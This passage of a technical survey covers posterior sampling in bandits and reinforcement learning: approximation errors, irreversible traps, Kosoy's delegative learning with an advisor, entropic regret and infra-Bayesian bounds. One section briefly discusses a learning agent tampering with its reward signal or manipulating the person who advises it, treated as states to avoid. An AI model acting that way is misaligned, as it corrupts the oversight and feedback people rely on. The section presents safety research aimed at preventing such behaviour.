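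An ensemble of at most $d/2$ models can fail completely. Suppose the actions fill the $d$-dimensional unit ball. Each model starts at a random vector, and the learner only takes actions that are linear combinations of these vectors. Its data concern only those directions, so it never explores at least half of the dimensions. Janz and colleagues show that, for some environment, the regret is at least 1/4 per round forever with probability at least 1/2.

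Variational methods approximate the posterior $\rho_t$ by the distribution $Q$ in a simple family that minimises $D(Q\,\|\,\rho_t)$. Often the parameters are assumed to be independent under $Q$. If two parameters have posterior variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the best independent Gaussian gives each a variance of only 0.19. The learner may then explore too little. In simulations by Phan and colleagues with 50 correlated arms, adding random pulls reduced this method's regret.

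Clavier, Huix and Durmus (2023), in *VITS*, approximate the posterior with a Gaussian of any covariance, which they improve by a few gradient steps per round. For linear contextual bandits, they prove a regret bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. With a Gaussian prior and likelihood, the true posterior in this setting is Gaussian, so the theorem mainly concerns error from the optimisation. It does not cover posteriors that no Gaussian can fit well.

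**Langevin sampling.** The learner moves a parameter repeatedly towards higher posterior density and adds noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\nabla\log\rho_t(\theta) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim N(0, I).$$

After many small steps, $\theta$ is approximately a posterior sample. For a one-dimensional Gaussian posterior with variance $v$, the samples have a long-run variance of $v/(1-\eta/(2v))$. A step size of $\eta = v$ doubles the variance, and at $\eta = 2v$ the process no longer converges. Since $v$ shrinks as data accumulate, the step size must shrink too.

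The algorithm in *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes one Langevin step per reward and averages it into a running estimate with decreasing weights, instead of approximating a new posterior each time. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to each estimate before choosing an arm. For smooth reward models with strongly log-concave likelihoods, its worst-case regret has order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, and its memory use does not grow with the horizon. The proof shows directly that the estimates approach the true parameters, so it does not need the samples to match a posterior.

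The experiments used a modified version that starts by pulling every arm several times and averages over several recent rewards. Regret grew almost linearly when there were too few initial pulls, the averaging window was too short, or too little noise was added.

### Checking a learner before and during use

If the probability of choosing an arm falls close to zero after only a few pulls, the posterior may be wrong. In the two-arm example, five pulls can raise the odds of one case to at most $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$, so a correct sampler must still pick the other arm with probability at least about 0.12. In more complex models, we can check for this problem by drawing many samples from the approximate posterior and recording how often each arm is best. Small ensembles are especially prone to it. If an arm has a 3% chance of being best, there is a 74% chance that it is not best in any of ten independent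 posterior samples.

Simulated environments allow a calibration test:

1. Draw an environment from the learner's prior and run the learner in it for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Draw 99 samples from its approximate posterior and find the rank of the true value of some quantity, such as the mean reward of arm 1, among them.
3. Repeat many times and plot the ranks.

With exact sampling, probability matching makes all 100 ranks equally likely. Too many ranks at both ends mean the posterior is too narrow, and too many in the middle mean it is too wide. The test can't detect a wrong prior or a missing hypothesis because it draws the truth from the learner's own prior.

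To test the prior, we can draw environments from several plausible priors and run the learner with each prior. The table of regrets for the two-arm example is a small version of this test. If regret rises sharply under a prior that experts find reasonable, a broader prior or a fractional posterior may be safer.

Phan and colleagues' simulations suggest a way to locate an approximation error in a problem small enough for exact inference. We can let exact Thompson sampling collect the data and use the approximation only to choose the actions that we score. If regret falls sharply, acting on the approximation had produced poor data, and forced exploration may help. If regret hardly changes, the error comes from the approximation's draws.

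Detecting that the prior omits the true model requires comparing the models' predictions with observed rewards. In the cycling example, the average reward of arm 1 after 100 pulls is about 0.4, with a standard error of 0.1. This is six standard errors from model 1's prediction and four from model 2's, which is enough to reject both. Comparing the models only with each other is much slower, because it takes about 400 pulls of arm 1 before its drift of −0.1 is two standard errors from zero.

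## Adding an advisor so that posterior sampling avoids traps

Suppose a learner has two actions, $a$ and $b$. In environment 1, action $a$ always gives a reward of 1, and action $b$ leads to a state where every reward is 0 forever. In environment 2, the two actions are swapped. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses these two environments to introduce *traps*, states that cause an unrecoverable loss of long-term value once the learner enters them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call essentially the same example the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

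No policy can do well in both environments. Let $p$ be the probability that a policy starts with $a$. A wrong first action loses the reward of all $T$ rounds, so the regret is at least $(1-p)T$ in environment 1 and at least $pT$ in environment 2. These bounds add up to $T$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more.

With a uniform prior, PSRL samples the wrong environment half the time and enters the trap. Its Bayesian regret is $T/2$, and no other policy has a lower one. But PSRL can also enter traps that are easy to avoid. Suppose a third action always gives a reward of 0.9 in both environments and is never fatal. Always taking it has a regret of 100 over 1,000 rounds. PSRL never takes it because it is not optimal in either environment, so its Bayesian regret is still 500.

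In the original example, the learner's first action removes all 0.693 nats of uncertainty, but the information is useless to a learner in a trap.

### Why episodic regret hides traps

Osband et al. and Goo and Hong avoid this problem in their regret bounds for PSRL by assuming that the environment resets after each episode. Suppose the two-environment example has 1,000 episodes of 20 steps. PSRL loses 20 in the first episode with probability 1/2, and either outcome reveals which action is safe, so its expected total regret is 10. In a single run of 20,000 steps, it would be 10,000.

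Some authors drop the resets but compare the learner in each episode with a policy that starts from the state the learner has reached. Once the learner is in the trap, every policy earns 0, so its regret is 0 from then on. A learner that enters the trap in the first episode can therefore have sublinear regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter, and this kind of regret barely increases when they do.

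Another option is to assume that there are no traps, as the version of PSRL for a single unbroken run does. Kosoy argues that none of these assumptions is acceptable for flying a spaceship or performing surgery, unless a simulation is accurate enough to train the learner safely. Without such a simulation, the learner must get some knowledge of the traps from elsewhere. Much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard for a person to formalise, so Kosoy instead lets the learner ask for help.

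### Delegating to a sane advisor

In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the learner can act itself or let an advisor choose the action. The advisor's action affects the environment just as the learner's own would, and the learner sees both the action and the next state. The environment never resets. The learner maximises reward discounted by a factor of $\gamma$, so its horizon, the number of rounds that matter, is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$, or about 1,000 rounds when $\gamma = 0.999$. Kosoy multiplies regret by $1-\gamma$ so that it lies between 0 and 1.

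The advisor has to be *ε-sane*, which means that in every state:

- it never takes an action that lowers the best long-run value still achievable; and
- it takes some long-run optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$.

An ε-sane advisor can still make poor decisions. A four-armed bandit has no traps, so even an advisor that pulls arms at random is ε-sane for $\epsilon = 0.2$. A learner that always delegated to it would lose reward at a constant rate. The learner therefore has to learn from the advisor which actions are safe and then do better than the advisor.

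The requirement was stricter in Kosoy's first version of the idea, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where only the advisor could see the rewards. There, the optimal action had to be the advisor's most likely choice.

### The algorithm

The learner starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses. Each one specifies both the transition probabilities and how the advisor behaves in every state. The learner knows the reward function. For each hypothesis, it works out a long-run optimal policy that uses only actions the advisor would take with probability above $\epsilon$ if that hypothesis were true. It then repeats these steps:

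1. At the start of each block of $\tau$ rounds, draw a hypothesis from the current belief.
2. In each round, find the optimal action under that hypothesis. If every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor a positive probability of taking this action in the current state, take it. Otherwise, delegate.
3. Update the belief by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after delegating, the advisor's action.
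4. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$, and rescale the rest.
5. If the sampled hypothesis is discarded during a block, spend the rest of the block on actions that pass the test in step 2 and delegate when there are none.

In the two-environment example, suppose the learner samples environment 1, where $a$ is optimal. A sane advisor would never take $a$ in environment 2, so the learner delegates. If the advisor takes $a$, the learner rules out environment 2 and takes $a$ by itself from then on. If the advisor takes $b$, the learner takes $b$ by itself from then on. The learner delegates only once, and its regret is zero.

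The threshold $\eta$ allows the learner to take calculated risks. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and a hypothesis with probability 0.005 implies that an action is fatal, the learner ignores that risk. Without a threshold, it might delegate to test a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million, which can yield almost no information.

### Spending the information budget

Kosoy's proof adapts Russo and Van Roy's. The learning target is the true hypothesis, whose initial entropy is $\ln N$. The learner loses reward by acting on a wrong hypothesis or by delegating to an advisor who chooses badly, and both reduce this entropy.

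For the first kind of loss, consider one block and scale its total reward to lie between 0 and 1. Let $q_j$ be the probability of hypothesis $j$ at the start of the block. Let $u_{kj}$ be the expected reward if $k$ is true and the learner samples $j$, and let $u_j$ be its average over $k$. The true and sampled hypotheses are independent draws from the same belief, so the loss from not sampling the true one is

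$$r = \sum_j q_j\,(u_{jj} - u_j).$$

The block's information gain $g$ satisfies

$$\begin{aligned} g &\ge 2\sum_{j,k} q_j q_k\,(u_{kj}-u_j)^2 \\ &\ge 2\sum_j q_j^2\,(u_{jj}-u_j)^2 \\ &\ge 2\eta\sum_j q_j\,(u_{jj}-u_j)^2 \ge 2\eta\, r^2. \end{aligned}$$

The first inequality is Pinsker's, and the second drops the terms with $j \ne k$. The third holds because every remaining hypothesis has probability at least $\eta$, and the last is Jensen's inequality. The information ratio $r^2/g$ is therefore at most $1/(2\eta)$. This is the usual bound of $K/2$ for $K$ arms, with hypotheses in place of arms, since at most $1/\eta$ hypotheses can have probability at least $\eta$.

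The $n$th block, counting from zero, has weight $(1-\gamma^\tau)\gamma^{n\tau}$ in the discounted total, and these weights add up to 1. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz and the budget of $\ln N$ limits the total loss from wrong samples to

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma^\tau)\ln N}{2\eta}}.$$

Delegations draw on the same budget, and each one yields a minimum amount of information. The learner usually delegates because the advisor would take the learner's preferred action with probability above $\epsilon$ under the sampled hypothesis, but never under another remaining hypothesis. Both hypotheses have probability at least $\eta$, so observing whether the advisor takes the action is informative. The learner also delegates when it has discarded the sampled hypothesis and no action passes the safety test. Any action the advisor then takes has probability zero under at least one remaining hypothesis, so the learner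 can eliminate that hypothesis.

In both cases, Kosoy proves that the expected information gain is at least

$$\eta\,\ln\!\Big(1 + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{1/\epsilon - 1}\Big),$$

which is roughly $\eta\epsilon/e$ when $\epsilon$ is small. For $\eta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it is 0.00038 nats. With ten hypotheses the budget is 2.30 nats, so the expected number of delegations is at most about 6,060, however long the learner runs.

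The loss from delegating has an additional factor of $1/\eta$ because the proof compares the optimal policy with a learner that always samples the true hypothesis but still delegates. The real learner samples the true hypothesis with probability at least $\eta$, so the comparison learner delegates at most $1/\eta$ times as often in a block as the real one.

Information-ratio proofs rely on the learner's belief being the true posterior. Discarding unlikely hypotheses violates this condition, since Bayes' rule never reduces a positive probability to zero just because it is small. Kosoy therefore imagines an extra signal that reveals the true hypothesis whenever the learner is about to discard it, so the learner never enters a trap. If the signal reveals nothing, the low-probability hypotheses must be false, and discarding them is consistent with Bayes' rule.

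The real learner has no such signal, but it behaves identically unless it discards the true hypothesis. It can discard hypotheses at most $N-1$ times, and each time the probability of discarding the true one is at most $\eta$. The probability of ever discarding it is at most $\eta(N-1)$, or 9% with ten hypotheses and $\eta = 0.01$. If that happens, the learner may enter a trap.

### The bounds and how slowly they fall

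The sum of these losses bounds the normalised regret, averaged over the $N$ hypotheses. Up to a constant factor, it is at most

$$\eta N + \frac{m}{\tau} + \sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\tau\ln N}{\eta}} + \frac{(1-\gamma)\tau\ln N}{\eta^2}\Big(\frac1\epsilon + A\Big),$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $m$ is roughly the most reward that a recoverable mistake can cost, averaged over the hypotheses.

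| Term | Source of the loss | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| $\eta N$ | Discarding the true hypothesis | Lower $\eta$ |
| $m/\tau$ | Ending a block in a worse but recoverable state | Longer blocks |
| Square-root term | Acting on a wrong hypothesis | Higher $\eta$, shorter blocks |
| Last term | Letting the advisor choose | Higher $\eta$, shorter blocks |

The number of delegations also has a bound. Again averaged over hypotheses and up to a constant, the probability of more than $n$ delegations is at most

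$$\eta N + \frac{\ln N}{n\,\eta}\Big(\frac1\epsilon + A\Big).$$

The first term again covers the cases where the learner has discarded the true hypothesis, for which the proof does not bound how often the learner delegates. The second term comes from applying Markov's inequality to the expected number of delegations.

The best choice is to let $\eta$ shrink like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $\tau$ grow like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. All four terms then fall like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. Halving the normalised regret therefore requires reducing $1-\gamma$ by a factor of 16, which makes the horizon 16 times as long, whereas with a $\sqrt T$ bound a horizon four times as long would be enough. The number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, so making the horizon 16 times as long doubles the number of delegations and reduces the share of rounds with a delegation by a factor of eight.

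Tightening the bound of $1/(2\eta)$ on the information ratio would not improve the overall rate. The Cauchy–Schwarz step from the bandit proof gives a bound of $N/2$, which is smaller because $\eta$ must be below $1/N$. With that bound, the square-root term would fall like $(1-\gamma)^{3/8}$, but the other three terms would still fall like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$.

For a bound that holds in every environment on the list, Kosoy divides by the prior probability of $1/N$, which multiplies the regret bound by $N$:

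$$\Big(N^6\,\ln N\,\big(\tfrac1\epsilon + A\big)(m+1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

Kosoy leaves the constant factor unspecified. If it is 1, and there are ten hypotheses, four actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 9$, the bounds require the following horizons:

| Limit on normalised regret | Horizon needed, average over hypotheses | Horizon needed, every hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uninformative) | 32,000 rounds | 320 million rounds |
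| 0.1 | 320 million rounds | 3.2 trillion rounds |

The worst-case bound requires a horizon that grows slightly faster than $N^6$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, so doubling $N$ multiplies the horizon by more than 64. Twenty independent yes-or-no questions about the environment give about a million hypotheses. The theorem shows that sublinear regret is possible without resets, but the horizon it requires is far too long to be practical. Kosoy expects that bounds in terms of the numbers of states and actions are also possible, and later work replaces $N$ with measures of dimension.

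The learner must also know the discount factor in advance, because $\eta$ and $\tau$ depend on it. The guarantee does not cover one fixed learner that keeps improving as the horizon grows.

### What the advisor has to know

The theorem assumes that the advisor already knows how to avoid every trap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy's 2017 post on an earlier version, describes the advisor assumption as "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". The assumption also excludes the use that interested Kosoy most, in which an AI system prevents a catastrophe that people could not prevent on their own.

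The algorithm is very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose the advisor in the two-environment example takes the fatal action by mistake once in 1,000 times, and both hypotheses correctly include this error rate. Each action now has a positive probability under both hypotheses, so both actions pass the safety test, which counts any action the advisor might take as safe. The learner therefore never delegates and gets no benefit from the advisor. It acts on its first sample and enters the trap half the time, as ordinary PSRL does.

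The stricter conditions in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* do allow for such mistakes. The advisor may choose any action, as long as worse actions are exponentially less likely. Fatal mistakes must also become rarer as the planning horizon grows.

*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, another post from 2017, relaxes the assumption differently. It divides states into safe ones and dangerous ones, in which a catastrophe is approaching. The advisor has to be sane only in the safe states and may lose some long-term value in the dangerous ones. The learner can then deal with a catastrophe that the advisor could not have averted alone, and the regret bound depends on how long dealing with it takes.

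An advisor may also not know which actions are fatal. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that no method can fully solve this problem, because an action may be fatal in one environment and necessary for high reward in another, with nothing to distinguish the two beforehand. Prior knowledge then limits what anyone can guarantee. The post proves a weaker result for advisors who act on uncertain beliefs. If those beliefs are well calibrated under the learner's prior, the learner's expected reward approaches the best possible given the advisor's beliefs. The advisor could then do no better by acting alone, though both could still enter a trap that the advisor had no reason to expect.

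The true environment and the advisor's true behaviour must also be among the $N$ hypotheses. The learner delegates only if the remaining hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do. If they all wrongly imply that a fatal action is safe, the learner takes that action without delegating. Once a single hypothesis remains, the learner never delegates again, even if that hypothesis is false.

The same approach covers tampering with the reward signal or with the advisor, for example by manipulating the person who gives advice. Kosoy's 2017 posts call the resulting states *corrupt* and treat them as traps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, says in its 2019 announcement *New paper* that the learner then avoids tampering under certain assumptions, including that the advisor's own actions do not lead from an uncorrupt state to a corrupt one. MIRI acknowledges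 "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions" but reports Kosoy's view that the models already capture some of the most essential features of the problem.

### Asking for help without a posterior

Later work keeps the advisor but drops posterior sampling. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. The paper proves that in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, a learner can bring both its regret and its rate of asking towards zero.

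In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to maximising reward in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and no resets. Kosoy's setting has finitely many states, so a learner with enough time could ask about each one. With infinitely many states, it has to judge whether a new state is similar to one it has already asked about.

The algorithm predicts the mentor's action in the current state. It looks for the nearest state in which it asked for help and saw the mentor take that action. If that state is close enough, the algorithm takes the predicted action. Otherwise, it asks for help and copies the mentor. The proof assumes that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in a similar state. For example, a treatment that is right for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually be right for a 3.1 mm spot.

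If states have $n$ numerical features, both regret and the number of questions are of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With one feature, this is $T^{3/4}$, the same rate as Kosoy's when regret is not normalised. With ten features, it is $T^{21/22}$, and halving the average regret takes about four million times as many rounds. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Besides having a slow rate, the algorithm requires a perfect measure of how similar two states are.

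The learner has no prior over environments, so it doesn't need Kosoy's list of hypotheses and doesn't have to compute a posterior over them. However, it still needs a class of policies that includes the mentor's. Its guarantee is also weaker in one respect, because it bounds regret relative to the mentor. If the mentor is safe but mediocre, the theorem guarantees only mediocre performance, whereas Kosoy's learner approaches optimal reward even if the advisor takes the optimal action only one time in ten.

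## Why learning-theoretic alignment proposals use posterior sampling

Delegative reinforcement learning belongs to a research programme that treats alignment as a problem in learning theory and tries to prove that an agent will do well in very general environments. Posterior sampling suits this aim partly because it takes less computation than Bayes-optimal planning. A Bayes-optimal agent has to plan over everything it might learn later, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* notes that finding its policy is usually computationally intractable. A posterior-sampling agent needs only the optimal policy for the one hypothesis it has sampled.

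Posterior sampling also works with almost any prior. In the 2018 essay *Entropic Regret I*, Kosoy argues that a generally intelligent agent should detect patterns in its data, so its prior should favour simple hypotheses. A regret bound can reflect such a prior if it depends on the prior's entropy, but not if it depends only on the number of hypotheses. Suppose there are $2^k$ hypotheses of length $k$ bits for every $k \ge 1$, and the prior divides a total probability of $2^{-k}$ equally among them. This prior covers infinitely many hypotheses but has an entropy of only 2.77 nats, while a uniform prior over the hypotheses of up to 20 bits has an entropy of 14.6 nats.

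The guarantee is an average over the prior, so it gives no useful bound for any particular 20-bit hypothesis, which has a prior probability of about one in a million.

Entropy-based proofs also carry over from one class of hypotheses to another. Lu and Van Roy apply a single argument to linear bandits, finite MDPs and factored MDPs, in which each part of the state depends on only a few other parts. Kosoy used the technique for delegative learning before finding out that Russo and Van Roy had already published it for bandits.

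### Entropy and the prediction dimension

*Entropic Regret I* bounds regret in deterministic environments, where each hypothesis fixes the outcome of every action. The bound depends on the entropy of the prior and on the *prediction dimension* $d_P$. The prediction dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions and outcomes in which, at every step, the hypotheses that fit all the earlier outcomes don't all predict the same next outcome.

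The prediction dimension is never larger than the eluder dimension and can be smaller. Suppose a machine is of type A or type B, and each type has two possible settings. Test 1 reveals the type. Test 2 reveals the setting of a type A machine and reads "not A" for a type B machine. Test 3 reveals the setting of a type B machine and reads "not B" for a type A machine. The eluder dimension is 3, because each test separates a pair of hypotheses that the earlier tests do not distinguish. The prediction dimension is 2, because after any two informative results the learner can predict the third.

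An argument close to Kosoy's shows why this dimension limits the information ratio. Given a history, let $b(a)$ be the most likely outcome of action $a$, and let $\delta_a$ be the probability that the outcome is not $b(a)$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

1. Taking action $a$ yields at least $-\log(1-\delta_a) \ge \delta_a$ nats.
2. By probability matching, the round's expected regret is the average amount by which the sampled hypothesis overstates the reward of the chosen action. This can be positive only if the sampled or the true hypothesis differs from $b$ at that action. Let $v$ and $s$ be the probabilities of these two events, so $r \le v + s$.
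3. The probability $s$ is the average of $\delta_a$ over the chosen actions, so the information gain $g$ is at least $s$.
4. Among the actions with $\delta_a \le t$, at most $d_P$ are enough to settle the outcomes of the rest. The hypotheses that differ from $b$ at any of these actions therefore have a total probability of at most $(d_P+1)t$.
5. Setting $t = v/(2(d_P+1))$ shows that at least half of $v$ comes from actions that yield more than $t$ nats, so $g \ge v^2/(4(d_P+1))$.

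Together these steps give $r \le 3\sqrt{(d_P+1)\,g}$, so the information ratio is at most $9(d_P+1)$. With discount factor $\gamma$ and regret normalised to lie between 0 and 1, the usual argument then bounds Bayesian regret by

$$3\sqrt{(d_P+1)\,\mathbb{H}(\theta)\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

Kosoy applies the dimension to cellular automata, grids of cells that all follow the same local rule. A 100-by-100 grid of two-state cells has about $10^{3010}$ states, so a bound in terms of the number of states is useless. But if a cell's next state depends on five neighbouring cells and on which of four actions the agent takes, the rule is a table with only $2^5 \times 4 = 128$ entries. Every observation that the learner could not predict reveals at least one of these entries, so if the rewards are known, the prediction dimension is at most 128 for a grid of any size.

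### Why Kosoy dropped the entropy

To extend the result to many steps, *Entropic Regret I* divides time into episodes of $\tau$ steps and treats each sequence of $\tau$ actions as a single action. This does not increase the prediction dimension, and with resets the regret is of order $\sqrt{\tau(1-\gamma)}$ for a fixed prior. Without resets, the learner can end an episode in a worse state than it should. It can recover if there are no traps, but this adds a loss proportional to $1/\tau$. The total regret is smallest when $\tau$ grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/3}$, and it then falls only like $(1-\gamma)^{1/3}$. Halving it therefore takes a horizon eight times as long, compared with four times for fixed-length episodes with resets.

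Kosoy's attempts to include random transitions gave even slower rates. The follow-up essay *Dimensional regret without resets* therefore puts the entropic approach on hold and returns to Osband and Van Roy's confidence-set proof. That proof adds up prediction errors one step at a time, so longer episodes affect only a smaller term of the bound. The resulting bound on PSRL's Bayesian regret falls like $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, up to logarithmic factors, even with random transitions and no resets.

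The new bound depends on a version of the eluder dimension, the number of small balls needed to cover the hypothesis class, and the *local dimension*, which measures how many ways the prediction for a single state and action can vary. It no longer depends on the entropy, so a simplicity prior and a uniform prior over the same environments get the same guarantee. Kosoy considered the better rate more important.

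The new proof also has a stricter condition on traps. It rules out an unavoidable coin toss between a good permanent state and a bad one, since the learner can lose long-term value by bad luck. The earlier proof allowed this because no action lowers the expected long-term value. Kosoy warns that a delegative version would need a correspondingly better advisor. Cellular automata also become a problem again, because their local dimension grows exponentially with the size of the grid. A possible fix, from a July 2019 note, is to split each time step into successive steps that each decide one cell.

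### Exploring when a Bayes-optimal agent stops

Another attraction of posterior sampling for agents with very broad priors is that it keeps testing hypotheses that a Bayes-optimal agent would never test. Suppose a traveller can take a main road, which gives a reward of 0.5 every day, or a shortcut. The shortcut is safe with probability 0.4, giving a reward of 1, and otherwise fatal, making every later reward 0.

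The shortcut's expected long-run reward is 0.4 per day, so an agent that maximises expected reward stays on the main road forever and never gets evidence about the shortcut. A rule that takes the action most likely to be optimal under the posterior also stays on the main road. Thompson sampling takes the shortcut with probability 0.4 each day. If the shortcut is safe, the agent wastes an average of 1.5 days on the main road before finding this out.

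Occasional random exploration cannot fully replace posterior sampling. Suppose a hypothesis implies that the shortcut is fatal only on days 2, 4, 8, 16, ..., and the agent explores on day $t$ with probability $1/t$. There is a 29% chance that it never explores on any of those days, which could be the most valuable days. Thompson sampling tests the shortcut on such days with probability equal to the posterior probability of the alternative hypothesis.

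But if the shortcut is fatal, Thompson sampling is certain to take it eventually, because nothing it observes on the main road indicates the danger. Averaged over both cases, its long-run reward is 0.4 per day, compared with 0.5 for the agent that never explores.

The theoretical advantage of Thompson sampling therefore depends on how one defines success. A policy $\pi$ is *asymptotically optimal in mean* if, in every environment $\mu$ in the class,

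$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\big] \to 0,$$

where $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ is the best value still achievable after history $h_t$. In a trap both values are 0, so a traveller who has died on the shortcut counts as optimal. *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (2024) uses a similar measure called *residual regret*, which ignores the irreversible effects of past actions. The expected residual regret of Thompson sampling has an upper bound that falls exponentially fast to zero, while its standard regret can grow linearly or faster.

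### Agents that learn about each other

When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the others if its prior assigns nonzero probability to their policies, a condition game theorists call a *grain of truth*. This condition is hard to meet because a Bayesian agent is usually more complex than anything in its hypothesis class, so two such agents cannot easily be in each other's classes.

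Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, address this with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, even if the program consults the oracle. Suppose a program uses the oracle to check whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then outputs the less likely one. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random, which makes both outputs equally likely. Programs with such an oracle can compute a class of environments that includes every computable environment, and also environments that contain Bayes-optimal agents with priors over the same class.

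Even so, Bayes-optimal agents may fail to learn a game whose rules they do not know. In matching pennies, player 1 wins if the two coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues give each player a prior under which departing from a particular pattern of play almost surely leads to zero reward forever. Player 1 therefore keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins 2/3 of the rounds and player 2 wins 1/3, although either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern.

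Thompson samplers avoid this failure. In the general version, each agent draws an environment from its posterior and follows that environment's optimal policy long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future. For $\gamma = 0.99$, covering 99% of it takes 459 steps. The agent then draws again. The proof of convergence is short:

1. From one agent's point of view, the game and all the other agents form a single environment, which belongs to its hypothesis class.
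2. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so the agent's expected shortfall against the best response to the others tends to zero.
3. Values are bounded, so the probability that the shortfall exceeds any fixed $\epsilon$ also tends to zero.

Since this is true of every agent, their policies approach an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing only its own policy. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

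Reaching equilibrium does not imply cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who defect forever are in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone. The agents also need not learn how others would react in situations that never arise, so they may never discover that an offer to cooperate would succeed. Like asymptotic optimality, the theorem does not rule out a disaster before the agents reach equilibrium.

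Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) extend and repair the result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They point out that the 2016 paper had not correctly solved the original problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game, and they solve it. They also qualify the claim that Thompson sampling works with any prior. The theorem for Thompson sampling requires a prior that sums to 1 and that the agent can compute. The Solomonoff prior, a standard simplicity prior, halves a program's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. These weights add up to less than 1, so an attempt to draw a hypothesis can fail.

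All the agents must also share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, though perhaps reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. In a 2026 paper on robust bandits, Kosoy and Pathak still describe finding a general and natural class with a grain of truth as an open problem.

### When the hypotheses are all wrong

Reflective oracles are an elaborate way to keep the true environment in the hypothesis class. A real agent cannot exactly model a world that is larger than itself and contains other agents, so the true environment may lie outside its hypothesis class, where a regret bound proved for the class does not ensure good behaviour.

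*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with a bandit policy that takes a bad action as long as its observations alternate between 1 and 0, and switches permanently to the good action at the first deviation. In a bandit the alternation soon breaks, so the policy takes the bad action at most about 2.2 times on average, and its regret is tiny. In a world where the observations always alternate, it takes the bad action forever.

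*Infra-Bayesianism*, developed by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, addresses this by making hypotheses less specific. A hypothesis assigns each action a credal set of distributions over outcomes instead of a single distribution. The environment may use any distribution in the set, and the one it uses may change in response to the learner's past actions. The learner judges an action by its worst-case expected reward.

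For example, one hypothesis might be that arm 1 succeeds with probability at least 0.6 in every round, with no prediction about arm 2. This can be true even if the exact probability depends on a process far too complex for the learner to model. The learner's regret is measured against the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees, here 0.6 per round. This standard is weaker than the previous one, because a learner that stays with arm 1 and earns 0.6 per round has zero regret even if arm 2 always succeeds.

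Credal sets don't remove traps. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* treats traps as a separate problem that infra-Bayesianism is not meant to solve, and describes the guarantees then available for general infra-Bayesian agents as "pretty weak".

### Regret bounds with credal sets

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove stronger bounds for repeated decisions and episodic problems. Their algorithm does not draw a hypothesis. It estimates the environment and chooses an action distribution using a modified decision-estimation coefficient (DEC):

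$$\mathrm{dec}_\lambda = \min_\pi\max_M\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[V_M - \bar v(a) - \lambda\,D_H^2\big(\bar M(a)\to M(a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $V_M$ is the best reward that hypothesis $M$ guarantees, $\bar v(a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ under the current estimate $\bar M$, and $\lambda$ weighs information against regret as in the ordinary DEC. The arrow marks a one-sided distance that is zero whenever the estimated distribution lies inside the credal set $M(a)$. The learner therefore has no reason to reject a vague hypothesis just because a more precise one also fits.

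For $T$ rounds, the regret is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}^f_\epsilon + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T},$$

where $\mathrm{dec}^f_\epsilon$ is a "fuzzy" DEC that uses the best $\lambda$ for each $\epsilon$, $\beta$ bounds the total estimation error, $\alpha$ bounds how much the estimates overstate rewards, and $\delta$ is the probability that these bounds fail. With single distributions, accurate estimates cannot be very optimistic, but with credal sets they can. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction fits the hypothesis perfectly and is still too high.

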